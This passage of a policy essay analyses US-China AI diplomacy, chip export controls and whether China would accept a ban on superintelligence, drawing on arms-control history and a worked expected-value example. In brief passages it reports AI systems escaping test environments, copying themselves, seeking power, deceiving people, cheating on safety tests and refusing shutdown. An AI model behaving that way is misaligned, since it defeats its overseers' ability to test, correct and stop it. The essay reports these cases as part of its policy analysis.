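The public quarrel has since got worse. On 30 November the American government warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and China's commerce ministry called the warning malicious smearing. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that, in the same statement, the ministry described the rule on remote computing as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and objected to Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent's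 Treasury therefore runs both the dialogue and some of the measures that most annoy China.

On 4 December Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The same report mentions that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. Trump and Xi still expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports.

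### What the agreements cost

A government can promise almost anything about AI if it gives up nothing by keeping the promise, so it helps to sort the agreements by what each would require the two governments to give up.

| Kind of commitment | What the two governments have agreed | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | AI should stay under human control | Almost none |
| Communication channels | The Geneva talks, the AI dialogue, the incident channel | Officials' time, and some awkward disclosures |
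| Limits on use | Humans decide on nuclear weapons; by Bessent's account, humans take part in major military decisions | Small for nuclear weapons; possibly large for other forces |
| Limits on development | None | None yet; a ban would cost each side its most powerful future systems |

Trump's guardrails are missing from the table because nobody has said what they are.

The military promise would slow both armed forces if it required real human judgment in every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents. Under such a rule, neither side could easily tell whether the other was cheating, because a system with a human in charge looks much like one without. So far the two governments have avoided these problems by leaving the promise undefined, but Liao fears that, without clear limits, commanders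 under pressure will come to rely on what the machine recommends.

Bessent's plan to exchange good practice in testing models before release comes closest to a limit on development. Sharing a test obliges nobody to run it or act on the result, but a common standard would be useful if the two governments ever decided to hold back systems that failed. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in the Caixin essay that the dialogue should turn next to pre-release testing and to what developers must do before they release a system. Such a requirement would be the first to restrain companies, but it would still be far from a ban, because a developer could train a dangerous system and keep it for its own use.

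The path in the MIRI draft includes advance notice of very large training runs before any ban. Such notice would probably reveal more about Beijing's intentions. It would cost little money, but each government would have to disclose what its companies were planning. Nobody on either side has publicly proposed it.

### Why the agreements have lasted

Bessent told CNBC that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military promise, since the promise has "nothing to do with competition". He may be right, but only because the promise is so vague. The simplest explanation for why these agreements have survived the rivalry is that they do not restrict it. Each government can keep all of them and still build the largest data centres it can afford.

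McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. He accepts, however, that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His forecast has held so far, but only ten weeks have passed.

Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the Geneva talks were equally modest and led to no second round. Trump and Xi have also wanted their trade truce to last, and they have tied the AI dialogue to it. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, believes the Chinese leadership's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If so, Beijing continues the AI talks because ending them would endanger the truce, which it values more. It would then tolerate much American provocation for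 reasons that have little to do with AI.

Shenzhen is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the complaint about American policy, that containment makes China refuse to deal with Washington on AI at all. It is much weaker evidence about whether China would accept a ban. Nobody has tried to negotiate a limit that requires major sacrifices while tightening the chip controls, so we don't know whether one would have survived. A better test may come soon, because the truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it lapsed and officials kept meeting about AI, it would be hard to argue that the dialogue was only a by-product of the trade talks.

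## Would Beijing refuse a ban even if Washington gave up the race?

The AI talks have continued through several rounds of chip controls, but nobody in them has asked Beijing to give up much. A ban would require it to give up a great deal, and Chinese leaders might refuse for reasons that have little to do with the United States. American policy did cause one likely objection, the suspicion that a ban would be containment under another name. Chinese leaders also want to catch up, rely on AI for growth, dislike foreign inspectors and distrust arms control, and they may not fear superintelligence much. American policy may have caused each of these five other objections, made it worse, or had nothing to do with it.

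An objection can also outlast the policy that caused it, as Beijing's drive to replace American chips probably would.

### How worried is the Chinese government?

The best evidence that China's leaders worry about AI escaping control is Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). He asked how people could "get along with thinking machines", called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

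In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular. AI safety researchers worry most about a system smarter than people that pursues its own goals, and she doubts that he meant quite that. An essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power in a society full of AI. In Chinese policy, "controllable" has also meant politically controlled, secure against hackers or made in China.

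At a UN Security Council meeting in July 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said he wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to his mission's English text, which MIRI quotes. The UN's own translation, in the Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), has "pause button". In both versions Zhang was asking for AI to be testable and stoppable throughout its life, which falls well short of agreeing not to build it. He came closer to a ban in his next sentence, which urged leading companies to avoid developing "risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences", but he didn't name the technologies or ask governments to forbid them. A deputy minister from Mozambique went further at the same meeting, saying that if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence, governments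 should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it.

Chinese regulators have since become more specific than their leaders, and they evidently know about the behaviour that most alarms supporters of a ban. In September 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, written under the direction of China's internet regulator. The preface describes AI that already shows signs of improving itself at a growing pace, and calls for vigilance over whether it will outrun human foresight and control. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the framework also covers advanced AI that obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power, and that rules from May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, warned on 1 September about models that break out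 of test environments and attack real systems.

Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and believe that standards and state oversight can keep it under control. TC260's introduction to its principles calls promoting innovation the "first priority", while making the prevention of safety risks both the starting point and the goal of its work. On 15 September a journalist asked Guo Jiakun about the American calls for a slowdown and how China judged the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he answered that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control, but took no position on slowing down.

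MIRI lists Xi's and Zhang's remarks among its promising signs. They show that senior officials take loss of control seriously enough to mention it in public, but none of the officials MIRI quotes endorses a ban or even mentions superintelligence.

### The scientists who do want a ban

Chinese scientists have been much blunter. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, giving his personal view, told the Security Council at the meeting where Zhang spoke that AI carries a risk of human extinction. He said nobody had yet given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

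Some have asked for an outright ban. *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, along with strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed. They include Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The Future of Life Institute also lists Peng Zhang among the heads of AI companies who signed. Yi Zeng had earlier signed a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments. He and Zhang Yaqin also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

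These are prominent people at state institutions, and they don't seem to have suffered for it. In June 2026 Tsinghua University announced on its website that Yao and Zhang Yaqin had signed another declaration on AI safety (*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). The two men helped start the series of meetings behind it, along with the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It is apparently acceptable for an eminent Chinese scientist to call for a ban. But the signatories are a small group, and Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not argued for slowing down.

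They reach China's leaders partly through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Beijing presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it using dozens of interviews in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. The association brings together universities, state laboratories and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. It mainly represents China abroad and, as of mid-2025, did not test models itself, though some of its members do.

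Singer and colleagues think that the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backs them mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. They also suspect that the experts have influenced Xi's thinking. Xi first warned publicly about loss of control a year after they wrote, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

### Did the chip controls harden official language?

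Chinese officials became more willing to talk about AI's dangers after the October 2022 controls, which suggests the controls did not turn Beijing against limits on AI. MIRI's record of Chinese openness to governance begins with China's 2017 national AI plan, which already asked for AI to be safe and controllable. In 2021, a committee under the science ministry issued ethics guidelines saying that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time. Zhang repeated that idea at the Security Council nine months after the controls, and by 2026 Xi and the regulators were talking openly about loss of control.

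These warnings began to appear alongside complaints about other countries. In the speech with the pause button, Zhang also accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing the progress of others, a passage MIRI left out of its excerpt. He wanted each country to set up its own AI governance system, suited to its national conditions. Xi was milder in 2026, but in the same paragraph as his call for human control he asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept".

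China's official definition of AI risk now includes this complaint. The South Korean writer 정 points out that TC260's new framework lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. An appendix makes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides conditions of trustworthy AI. A Chinese delegate can therefore raise chip controls in a meeting about AI safety and still be following government guidance. American officials who want the talks to cover only safety may find that the two sides define safety differently.

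This comparison can't show what effect the controls had, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and governments everywhere then began to talk more about AI's dangers. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation in the DigiChina collection, that Chinese officials saw the safety of the most powerful systems as a distant problem while Chinese models were well behind, and began to take it up as their own companies approached the frontier. Chinese officials might have gone further towards limits without the controls, but their public statements show no sign that the controls made them less concerned about losing control of AI.

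### Catching up and growing

China's wish to lead in AI is older than the chip controls. The same 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Washington did not create that ambition and could not remove it by changing its own policy.

American policy has had more effect on Beijing's fear of falling further behind, because trying to keep the largest possible lead gives Chinese leaders good reason to be afraid. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that this fear mainly drives Beijing's priorities on AI, well ahead of worry about terrorists or criminals using dangerous models. He thinks China will refuse any serious limit as long as it believes it can close the gap.

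A ban would address China's fear, because the Americans would have to stop too, but not its ambition, because it would freeze China in second place. Lifting the chip controls alone could make a ban less attractive for a while. Chinese companies would catch up faster with more computing power, so Beijing would do better to wait until they had caught up before signing. Chinese leaders sometimes describe the race itself as the danger. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would bring on a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. He proposed rules under the United Nations as the remedy and did not mention anyone stopping.

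China's economic objection to a ban depends even less on American policy. Xi called AI a new engine of growth and a "rare, historic opportunity", and he valued China's core AI industries at a trillion yuan or more, roughly $140 billion. A government with those hopes would be reluctant to cap the technology even if it had no rival.

But a ban on training larger models might slow China's growth less than this suggests. Beijing's flagship policy, the AI Plus initiative, aims to put AI to work in factories, shops and homes, and under the MIRI draft companies could keep using their existing models. The economic harm would come later, as both foreign and Chinese models stopped improving. The ban would also weaken a strategy particular to Chinese companies, which have won customers abroad by releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify, because the draft limits how much further training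 anyone may do on an existing model. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees these open models as a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. These losses have little to do with American chip policy, though the terms of a ban could reduce them, for instance through generous exceptions for medicine and industry.

### Letting inspectors in

Beijing prefers to police its own companies. CNA reports that China relies on legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors that Anthropic wants inside AI developers. Admitting American inspectors to Chinese data centres would be a much bigger step than accepting such monitors. Some of China's reluctance comes from its political system and would exist under any American policy. The United States has shown similar reluctance. When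 Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

American chip controls make the problem worse. The MIRI draft would have each country declare all but its smallest chip clusters. Some Chinese clusters contain NVIDIA chips that American law barred from China, and their owners would have to report exactly which chips they had and where. While the controls remain in force, an honest declaration would give the Commerce Department a list of evaders to punish. Chinese companies would have a strong reason to hide chips even if they had no intention of breaking the ban, and hidden chips would wreck it. Washington could easily solve this by promising not to penalise anyone for chips declared under the agreement.

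The fear of spying would be harder to dispel. Inspectors learn where the most valuable computers are, and the draft allows members to bomb facilities that break the rules. Chinese officials who have read American remarks about spying on Chinese AI companies would worry about what else the inspectors were there to do. A friendlier Washington would reduce that worry, probably over many years.

### China's record on arms control

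McGuire expects Beijing to treat any limit on its AI as a form of arms control, which it distrusts. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, and he writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If China's leaders think the same way, they would see a treaty that leaves the United States ahead as a trap like the one the Soviet Union fell into.

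McGuire's second reason is that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but nine months afterwards their governments had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping its commitments, though he gives no examples there.

China has been more willing to join treaties that are open to every country. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, after denouncing it for years as unfair. China gave up little by joining, because the treaty allows it and four other countries to keep nuclear weapons and does not limit how many.

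The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for a ban. It bans a whole class of weapons for every member on the same terms. Members must declare relevant factories and admit international inspectors, who have visited Chinese plants hundreds of times. China and the United States both ratified it in April 1997. So Beijing has accepted a binding ban with foreign inspections on its own soil, which one would not expect from McGuire's account.

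The comparison has limits, though. Chemical weapons were of little military use to China by the 1990s, and the treaty gave Beijing something it wanted by obliging Japan to clear away those its army had abandoned there during the Second World War. China's leaders have staked the economy on AI. The chemical weapons inspectors also come from an international organisation, whereas the MIRI draft would put American officials inside Chinese training sites.

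The record suggests that China will sign a treaty that applies equally to everyone and does not fix China in an inferior position. It has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear arsenal with the United States, saying that the two countries with far larger arsenals should cut theirs first. The terms of MIRI's draft are equal, but it would take effect while the United States is ahead, so Beijing could see it as equal treatment or as a treaty that keeps China behind.

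China's distrust of arms control is much older than the rivalry over AI, and American talk of dominance has only given the sceptics another argument. Ending that talk would not protect an agreement from other disputes. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments still agreed that November that humans would control nuclear weapons, but that agreement needed no further meetings. A ban would need constant cooperation, including regular declarations and on-site inspections, which Beijing could suspend over Taiwan even if the United States had dropped every chip control.

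### What Washington could change

| Objection | Role of American policy | What dropping dominance policy would do |
|---|---|---|
| A ban is containment under another name | Caused it | Remove much of it, though slowly |
| Foreign inspectors are a threat | Made it worse | End the fear of sanctions over declared chips and ease the fear of spying |
| China must catch up | Made it worse | Ease the fear of falling behind and leave the ambition to lead |
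| Arms control favours the stronger side | Made it worse | Help a little; equal terms would help more |
| The economy depends on AI | Almost none | Nothing |
| Superintelligence is not an urgent danger | Almost none | Very little |

On this evidence, Beijing would probably refuse a ban today even if Washington gave up the race. The last two objections are enough by themselves, because a government that believes AI can be governed and counts on it for growth has no reason to stop at a limit that DeepSeek passed some time ago.

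These two objections are also connected. Chinese leaders who feared superintelligence as much as Andrew Yao does would not hesitate for long over the lost growth. The other objections would then matter a great deal, because they would determine whether Beijing sought safety in a treaty with Washington or in building faster than Washington. Dropping the dominance policy could therefore be necessary for a ban but not sufficient.

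A different change might do more to answer the objection at the bottom of the table: an American government could tell Beijing that it was frightened and share the test results that had frightened it. The United States has the strongest models and sees many of their failures first, but its president calls the danger a hoax. Mint notes that Beijing's reply to calls for a slowdown closely resembled his. Chinese officials might suspect a trick, as they did with Amodei, but their own experts could check some of the claims. According to 정, TC260's new framework already analyses cases of models that cheated on safety tests and refused to shut down.

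## Does a wider American lead make China more willing to agree?

If Chinese leaders will not stop while they think they can catch up, Washington could try to convince them that they can't. McGuire, who has made this argument most fully, calls the policy "maximum pressure". He led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations. His critics expect this policy to make Beijing less willing to sign any agreement.

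### The case for maximum pressure

Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire described three options for Washington. It could loosen the chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing kept its side of any agreement. It could leave its policy alone and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could close the loopholes in the controls and extend the American lead as far as possible, while holding talks only on safety. He thinks American security would depend on Chinese goodwill under the first option and on a disaster terrible enough to change minds in Beijing under the second.

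McGuire believes tighter controls could stretch the American lead from about eight months to between 18 and 24 months. Chinese companies buy some American chips, rent others abroad, smuggle some in, and make their own with American machinery, and he would stop all four. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If those estimates are right, closing these two routes would cut China's advanced computing power by about two-fifths.

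Chinese factories could not quickly make up the loss. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than NVIDIA's, and that Huawei's own plans implied the gap would grow to 17 times within two years. He thought China might lack the computing power for a leading training run by 2027 or 2028. Huawei has since brought its next generation of chips forward, so the gap may grow more slowly.

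McGuire expects that if Chinese leaders saw the American lead growing and saw American models as a grave threat, they would negotiate for even modest limits on those models. In this view, they would also keep the agreement, because they would expect the stronger American models to detect cheating and Washington to punish it.

This theory has a clear advantage over most arguments for a ban because it only requires Chinese leaders to fear American AI, not superintelligence itself. The state security minister's warnings about foreign hacking tools suggest that they already fear American AI. Rivals can also cooperate on safety while they compete. McGuire gives the example of the coded lock that American engineers developed to stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a nuclear weapon. Washington quietly cooperated with the Russians on it.

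Amodei described a more generous version in a late 2024 essay, which The Cairo Review quotes. A coalition of democracies would block its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority, but share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Its worst adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". McGuire offers China less. He wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so Beijing could not negotiate their removal there.

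McGuire's agreement would also be much weaker than a ban, with only modest constraints on American AI. He relies on the American lead to make China comply, so an American government that followed his reasoning would be reluctant to stop extending it. Others want the lead for its own sake. The head of a major AI laboratory told Sebastian Mallaby, the podcast's host, that slowing China down for three or four years would be enough, because by then the race would be over. Someone who believes that has no reason to give up the lead for a treaty.

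### The case against it

Mallaby supported the 2022 controls when they came out but now doubts them. He thinks Washington had to choose between countering a powerful China and stopping powerful AI from spreading to terrorists and rogue states, and that by making China the enemy it gave up the chance to work with China to control that spread. A joint agreement could have worked like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with both powers supplying AI to countries that accepted safety conditions.

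McGuire answers that the Biden administration considered joint management and thought it far riskier than a large American lead. Because Beijing distrusts arms control, he sees no cooperation that the controls could destroy. Mallaby disagrees, partly because on a recent trip to China he found academics and the heads of AI laboratories debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. His impression is useful, but they would not decide on a treaty, and nobody can know what Beijing would have said in 2022.

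Some critics doubt that export controls can produce a long lead. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, gives three reasons. High demand for chips makes smuggling profitable, and developers such as DeepSeek get more out of the chips they have by improving their methods. Countries also benefit from using AI, which does not always require the best chips. The article argues that adversaries will get around any single point of control, so it recommends adding limits on training compute, on the use of finished models and on cloud access. A government could accept all of this and still apply maximum pressure by using these additional controls.

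McGuire thinks the chip controls hurt China more each year, because each new generation of models needs many more chips. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 did not surprise him, since a state-backed effort could still afford to build a good model at that time.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, has a different objection. He thinks Beijing would rather accept worse Chinese chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States. If so, the controls only help the government push Chinese companies towards Huawei. According to Reuters, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Trump made the same point, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ.

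If MacCarthy is right, a longer lead might not make Beijing give up hope of catching up, because its leaders already expect to be behind for years and have planned for it. McGuire's argument works only if they conclude that the gap is permanent, or at least that it will last through the years when AI matters most.

In his Cairo Review essay, Triolo worries more about what Beijing would do if it did lose hope. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to general AI with chips made in Taiwan, they might act against Taiwan when they otherwise would not. Either government might consider a cyberattack or a military strike on the other's data centres. McGuire assumes that a frightened rival will negotiate, but it could also attack, and it has least to lose by attacking when it expects to lose for good. Triolo would start with talks about general AI and ease some controls, such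 as those on chips for running finished models, to build confidence.

A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants competed in a simplified AI race where unsafe development was faster. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. This supports the critics only weakly, because the players were individuals, not governments. How people raced may also be a poor guide to whether they would have signed an agreement to stop.

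In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes an alternative to pressure that relies on trade. He notes that many American companies use Chinese open models and that Washington is moving towards banning those models on security grounds. He proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that auditors test every model against them before release, whichever country it comes from. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to accept safety tests, because passing would keep the American market open to them. Market access would not work as a reward for accepting a ban on superintelligence, because the ban would take away the better models that companies hoped to sell.

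### How soon superintelligence might arrive

Much of this dispute depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive. In January 2026 Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals could not quickly imitate it, so the United States should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that if superintelligence is far away, a lead of a year or two gives no decisive advantage, and strict controls mainly shut American companies out of the largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

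The Brookings article concluded in February 2026 that superintelligence was not close, because making models larger no longer seemed to improve them much. That conclusion looks much weaker now. By May, McGuire was writing that AI models doubled in capability every four months, and over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. But someone who expects slow progress still has good reason to reject maximum pressure, as the article argues.

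Short timelines support McGuire's argument in one respect, because China would have less time to replace American chips. But they also make the dangers Triolo describes more serious, and they leave few years to rebuild the trust that the controls had damaged. The Cairo Review essay adds that some supporters of the controls admitted in 2025 that a clear American advantage might take a decade to appear. If superintelligence came sooner, pressure would not produce a ban in time.

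### A worked example

The two sides disagree mostly about which of Beijing's calculations would change under pressure. The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show why this matters, though no government makes decisions by formula.

Suppose China must either accept a ban or keep racing, and that its leaders value the possible outcomes as follows:

- W = 100 if China wins the race
- L = 20 if China loses the race
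- B = 50 if both countries keep the ban
- S = 10 if China keeps the ban and the United States breaks it
- 0 if the race ends in catastrophe

Let p be China's chance of winning the race, c the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the United States keeps the deal. China accepts the ban if

qB + (1 − q)S > (1 − c)(pW + (1 − p)L)

The left side is China's expected value from the ban, and the right side is its expected value from racing. With initial values of p = 0.4, c = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the ban is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 and racing is worth 0.9 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20) = 46.8, so China refuses.

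| Situation | p | c | q | Ban | Racing | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 42 | 46.8 | Refuses |
| Pressure halves China's chance of winning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 42 | 32.4 | Accepts |
| The same pressure also damages trust | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30 | 32.4 | Refuses |
| No pressure, but a greater danger of catastrophe | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 42 | 36.4 | Accepts |

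McGuire's theory is that pressure lowers p, and here it would be enough to bring p below one third. The critics' theory is that pressure also lowers q. McGuire could be right even if trust fell, because with p at 0.2 China accepts as long as q stays above 0.56. Without pressure, q would have to exceed 0.92, which is a lot to expect between these two governments.

Pressure could also lower B, the value to China of a ban that both sides keep. A ban freezes the gap between the two countries, so the longer the American lead, the further behind China would have to stop. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.8, China would go back to refusing once B fell below 38. McGuire might reply that pressure also lowers L, because losing to a far stronger rival would be worse, and that this would make racing less attractive.

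The United States has to accept the ban too, and pressure that makes China more willing to do so makes the United States less willing. Assume that the United States puts the same values as China on winning, losing and keeping to a ban that the other side breaks, and that each trusts the other equally. At the starting point, racing is worth 61.2 to the United States, so it would accept a ban only if it valued a working one at more than 74. Once pressure has halved China's chances of winning, racing is worth 75.6 to the United States, and a working ban would have to be worth more than 92, which is nearly as much as winning.

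A greater danger of catastrophe makes racing worse for both governments. With c at 0.3 and no pressure, Washington would accept a ban that it valued at more than 57. In this example, evidence that racing is dangerous makes both governments more willing to accept a ban, while a wider lead can do so for only one of them.

Economists have studied the same trade-offs in fuller models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and calculates how much harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to do before pausing served each state's own interest. The model accounts for the gap between the two states and the size of the winner's advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is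 low and cannot keep racing if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when each can hide its abilities from the other. The last result is a reason to care about inspections even when both sides are afraid of disaster.

### Three cases from nuclear history

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Inspectors would watch the rest, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy its bombs before any controls were set up, and by the end of the year Soviet opposition had defeated the plan.

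The United States had also tried to restrict the supply of a key material for the bomb, much as chip controls restrict the supply of hardware for AI. From 1944 the Americans and the British bought up uranium ore around the world, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. But Soviet engineers found ore in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, worked partly from stolen American designs, and tested a bomb in August 1949.

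The Baruch Plan is awkward for McGuire's argument, but he can reasonably reply that Stalin thought, correctly, that he could catch up, so the condition that is supposed to make a rival bargain was missing. The Americans also had only about ten bombs in 1946, which limited how much they could threaten. Stalin might have refused whatever the balance of power, because the plan would have sent foreigners all over his closed state. The order of the steps was another obstacle, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own project while the Americans still had their bombs. Beijing could raise a similar objection to the MIRI draft, which would leave the Americans with the stronger models.

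The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One agreement was a treaty restricting missile defences, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union had more launchers and the United States had more warheads, so neither had to accept being the weaker side. Critics of maximum pressure can point out that the Soviet Union spent the 1960s building missiles and agreed to limits only when it was no longer behind.

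Other conditions besides parity had changed. Satellites could now count missiles, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Both wanted to avoid the expense of missile defences, and Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 had given Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington. American officials also believed their missile defence programme had given them something to bargain with, so American pressure may have contributed.

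Parity might help an AI agreement less than it helped missile agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an AI pause between two countries, finds that equals can keep an agreement only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage is long enough. In 1972 a few hundred hidden missiles would not have let either side win a nuclear war. But if a few months of secret AI progress could decide the race, two equal powers would each have a strong reason to cheat, or to suspect the other of cheating.

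The strongest example for supporters of pressure is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering talks. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in March 1985, and in December 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each country let the other's inspectors in.

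Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the month the talks resumed, and he may have mattered more than the missiles. He wanted to spend less on weapons, thought nuclear war was unwinnable, and had seen at Chernobyl in 1986 how much damage a single reactor accident could do. Under his predecessors, the Soviets had responded to the same pressure only by walking out. China has had no comparable change of leadership, and Xi expects to stay in power.

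The INF case also differs from McGuire's proposal because the Americans had offered since 1981 to give up the missiles they were using as pressure, and they did give them up. McGuire would keep the chip controls out of the talks, so China could not end the pressure by agreeing to anything. The INF case supports threatening something and then trading it away, which is closer to what Amodei described in 2024 than to McGuire's version of maximum pressure. NATO also deployed the missiles in response to a Soviet deployment, when the two arsenals were roughly equal, and did not expect 572 missiles to leave Moscow permanently behind.

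The hotline and partial test ban of 1963, which McGuire mentions, are a better example of a weaker power agreeing to restraint. Moscow accepted both even though the United States had many times more nuclear weapons. The ban left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both, so in the terms of the example, c had risen. This fits the option of waiting for a crisis, which McGuire rejects because of the harm a crisis might do. After 1963 the Soviet Union built missiles as fast as it could, so being far behind did not make it accept being weaker.

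China's record with nuclear weapons also suggests that being behind does not make it more willing to agree. It has been far behind the United States since its first test in 1964 and has never negotiated limits on its arsenal with Washington. A supporter of pressure could answer that China did not need to, since a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. It is unclear whether having the second-best AI would protect a country in the same way. If it would not, Chinese leaders might care more about falling behind in AI than they did about having fewer warheads.

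### Pressure and talks in November 2026

American policy in November 2026 came close to what McGuire recommends. Bessent had pushed for months for a measure to show resolve over chips, and he got the rule on rented computing power a few hours before he left for Asia for planned talks on AI safety with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports this and describes the rule as strengthening his position in the talks.

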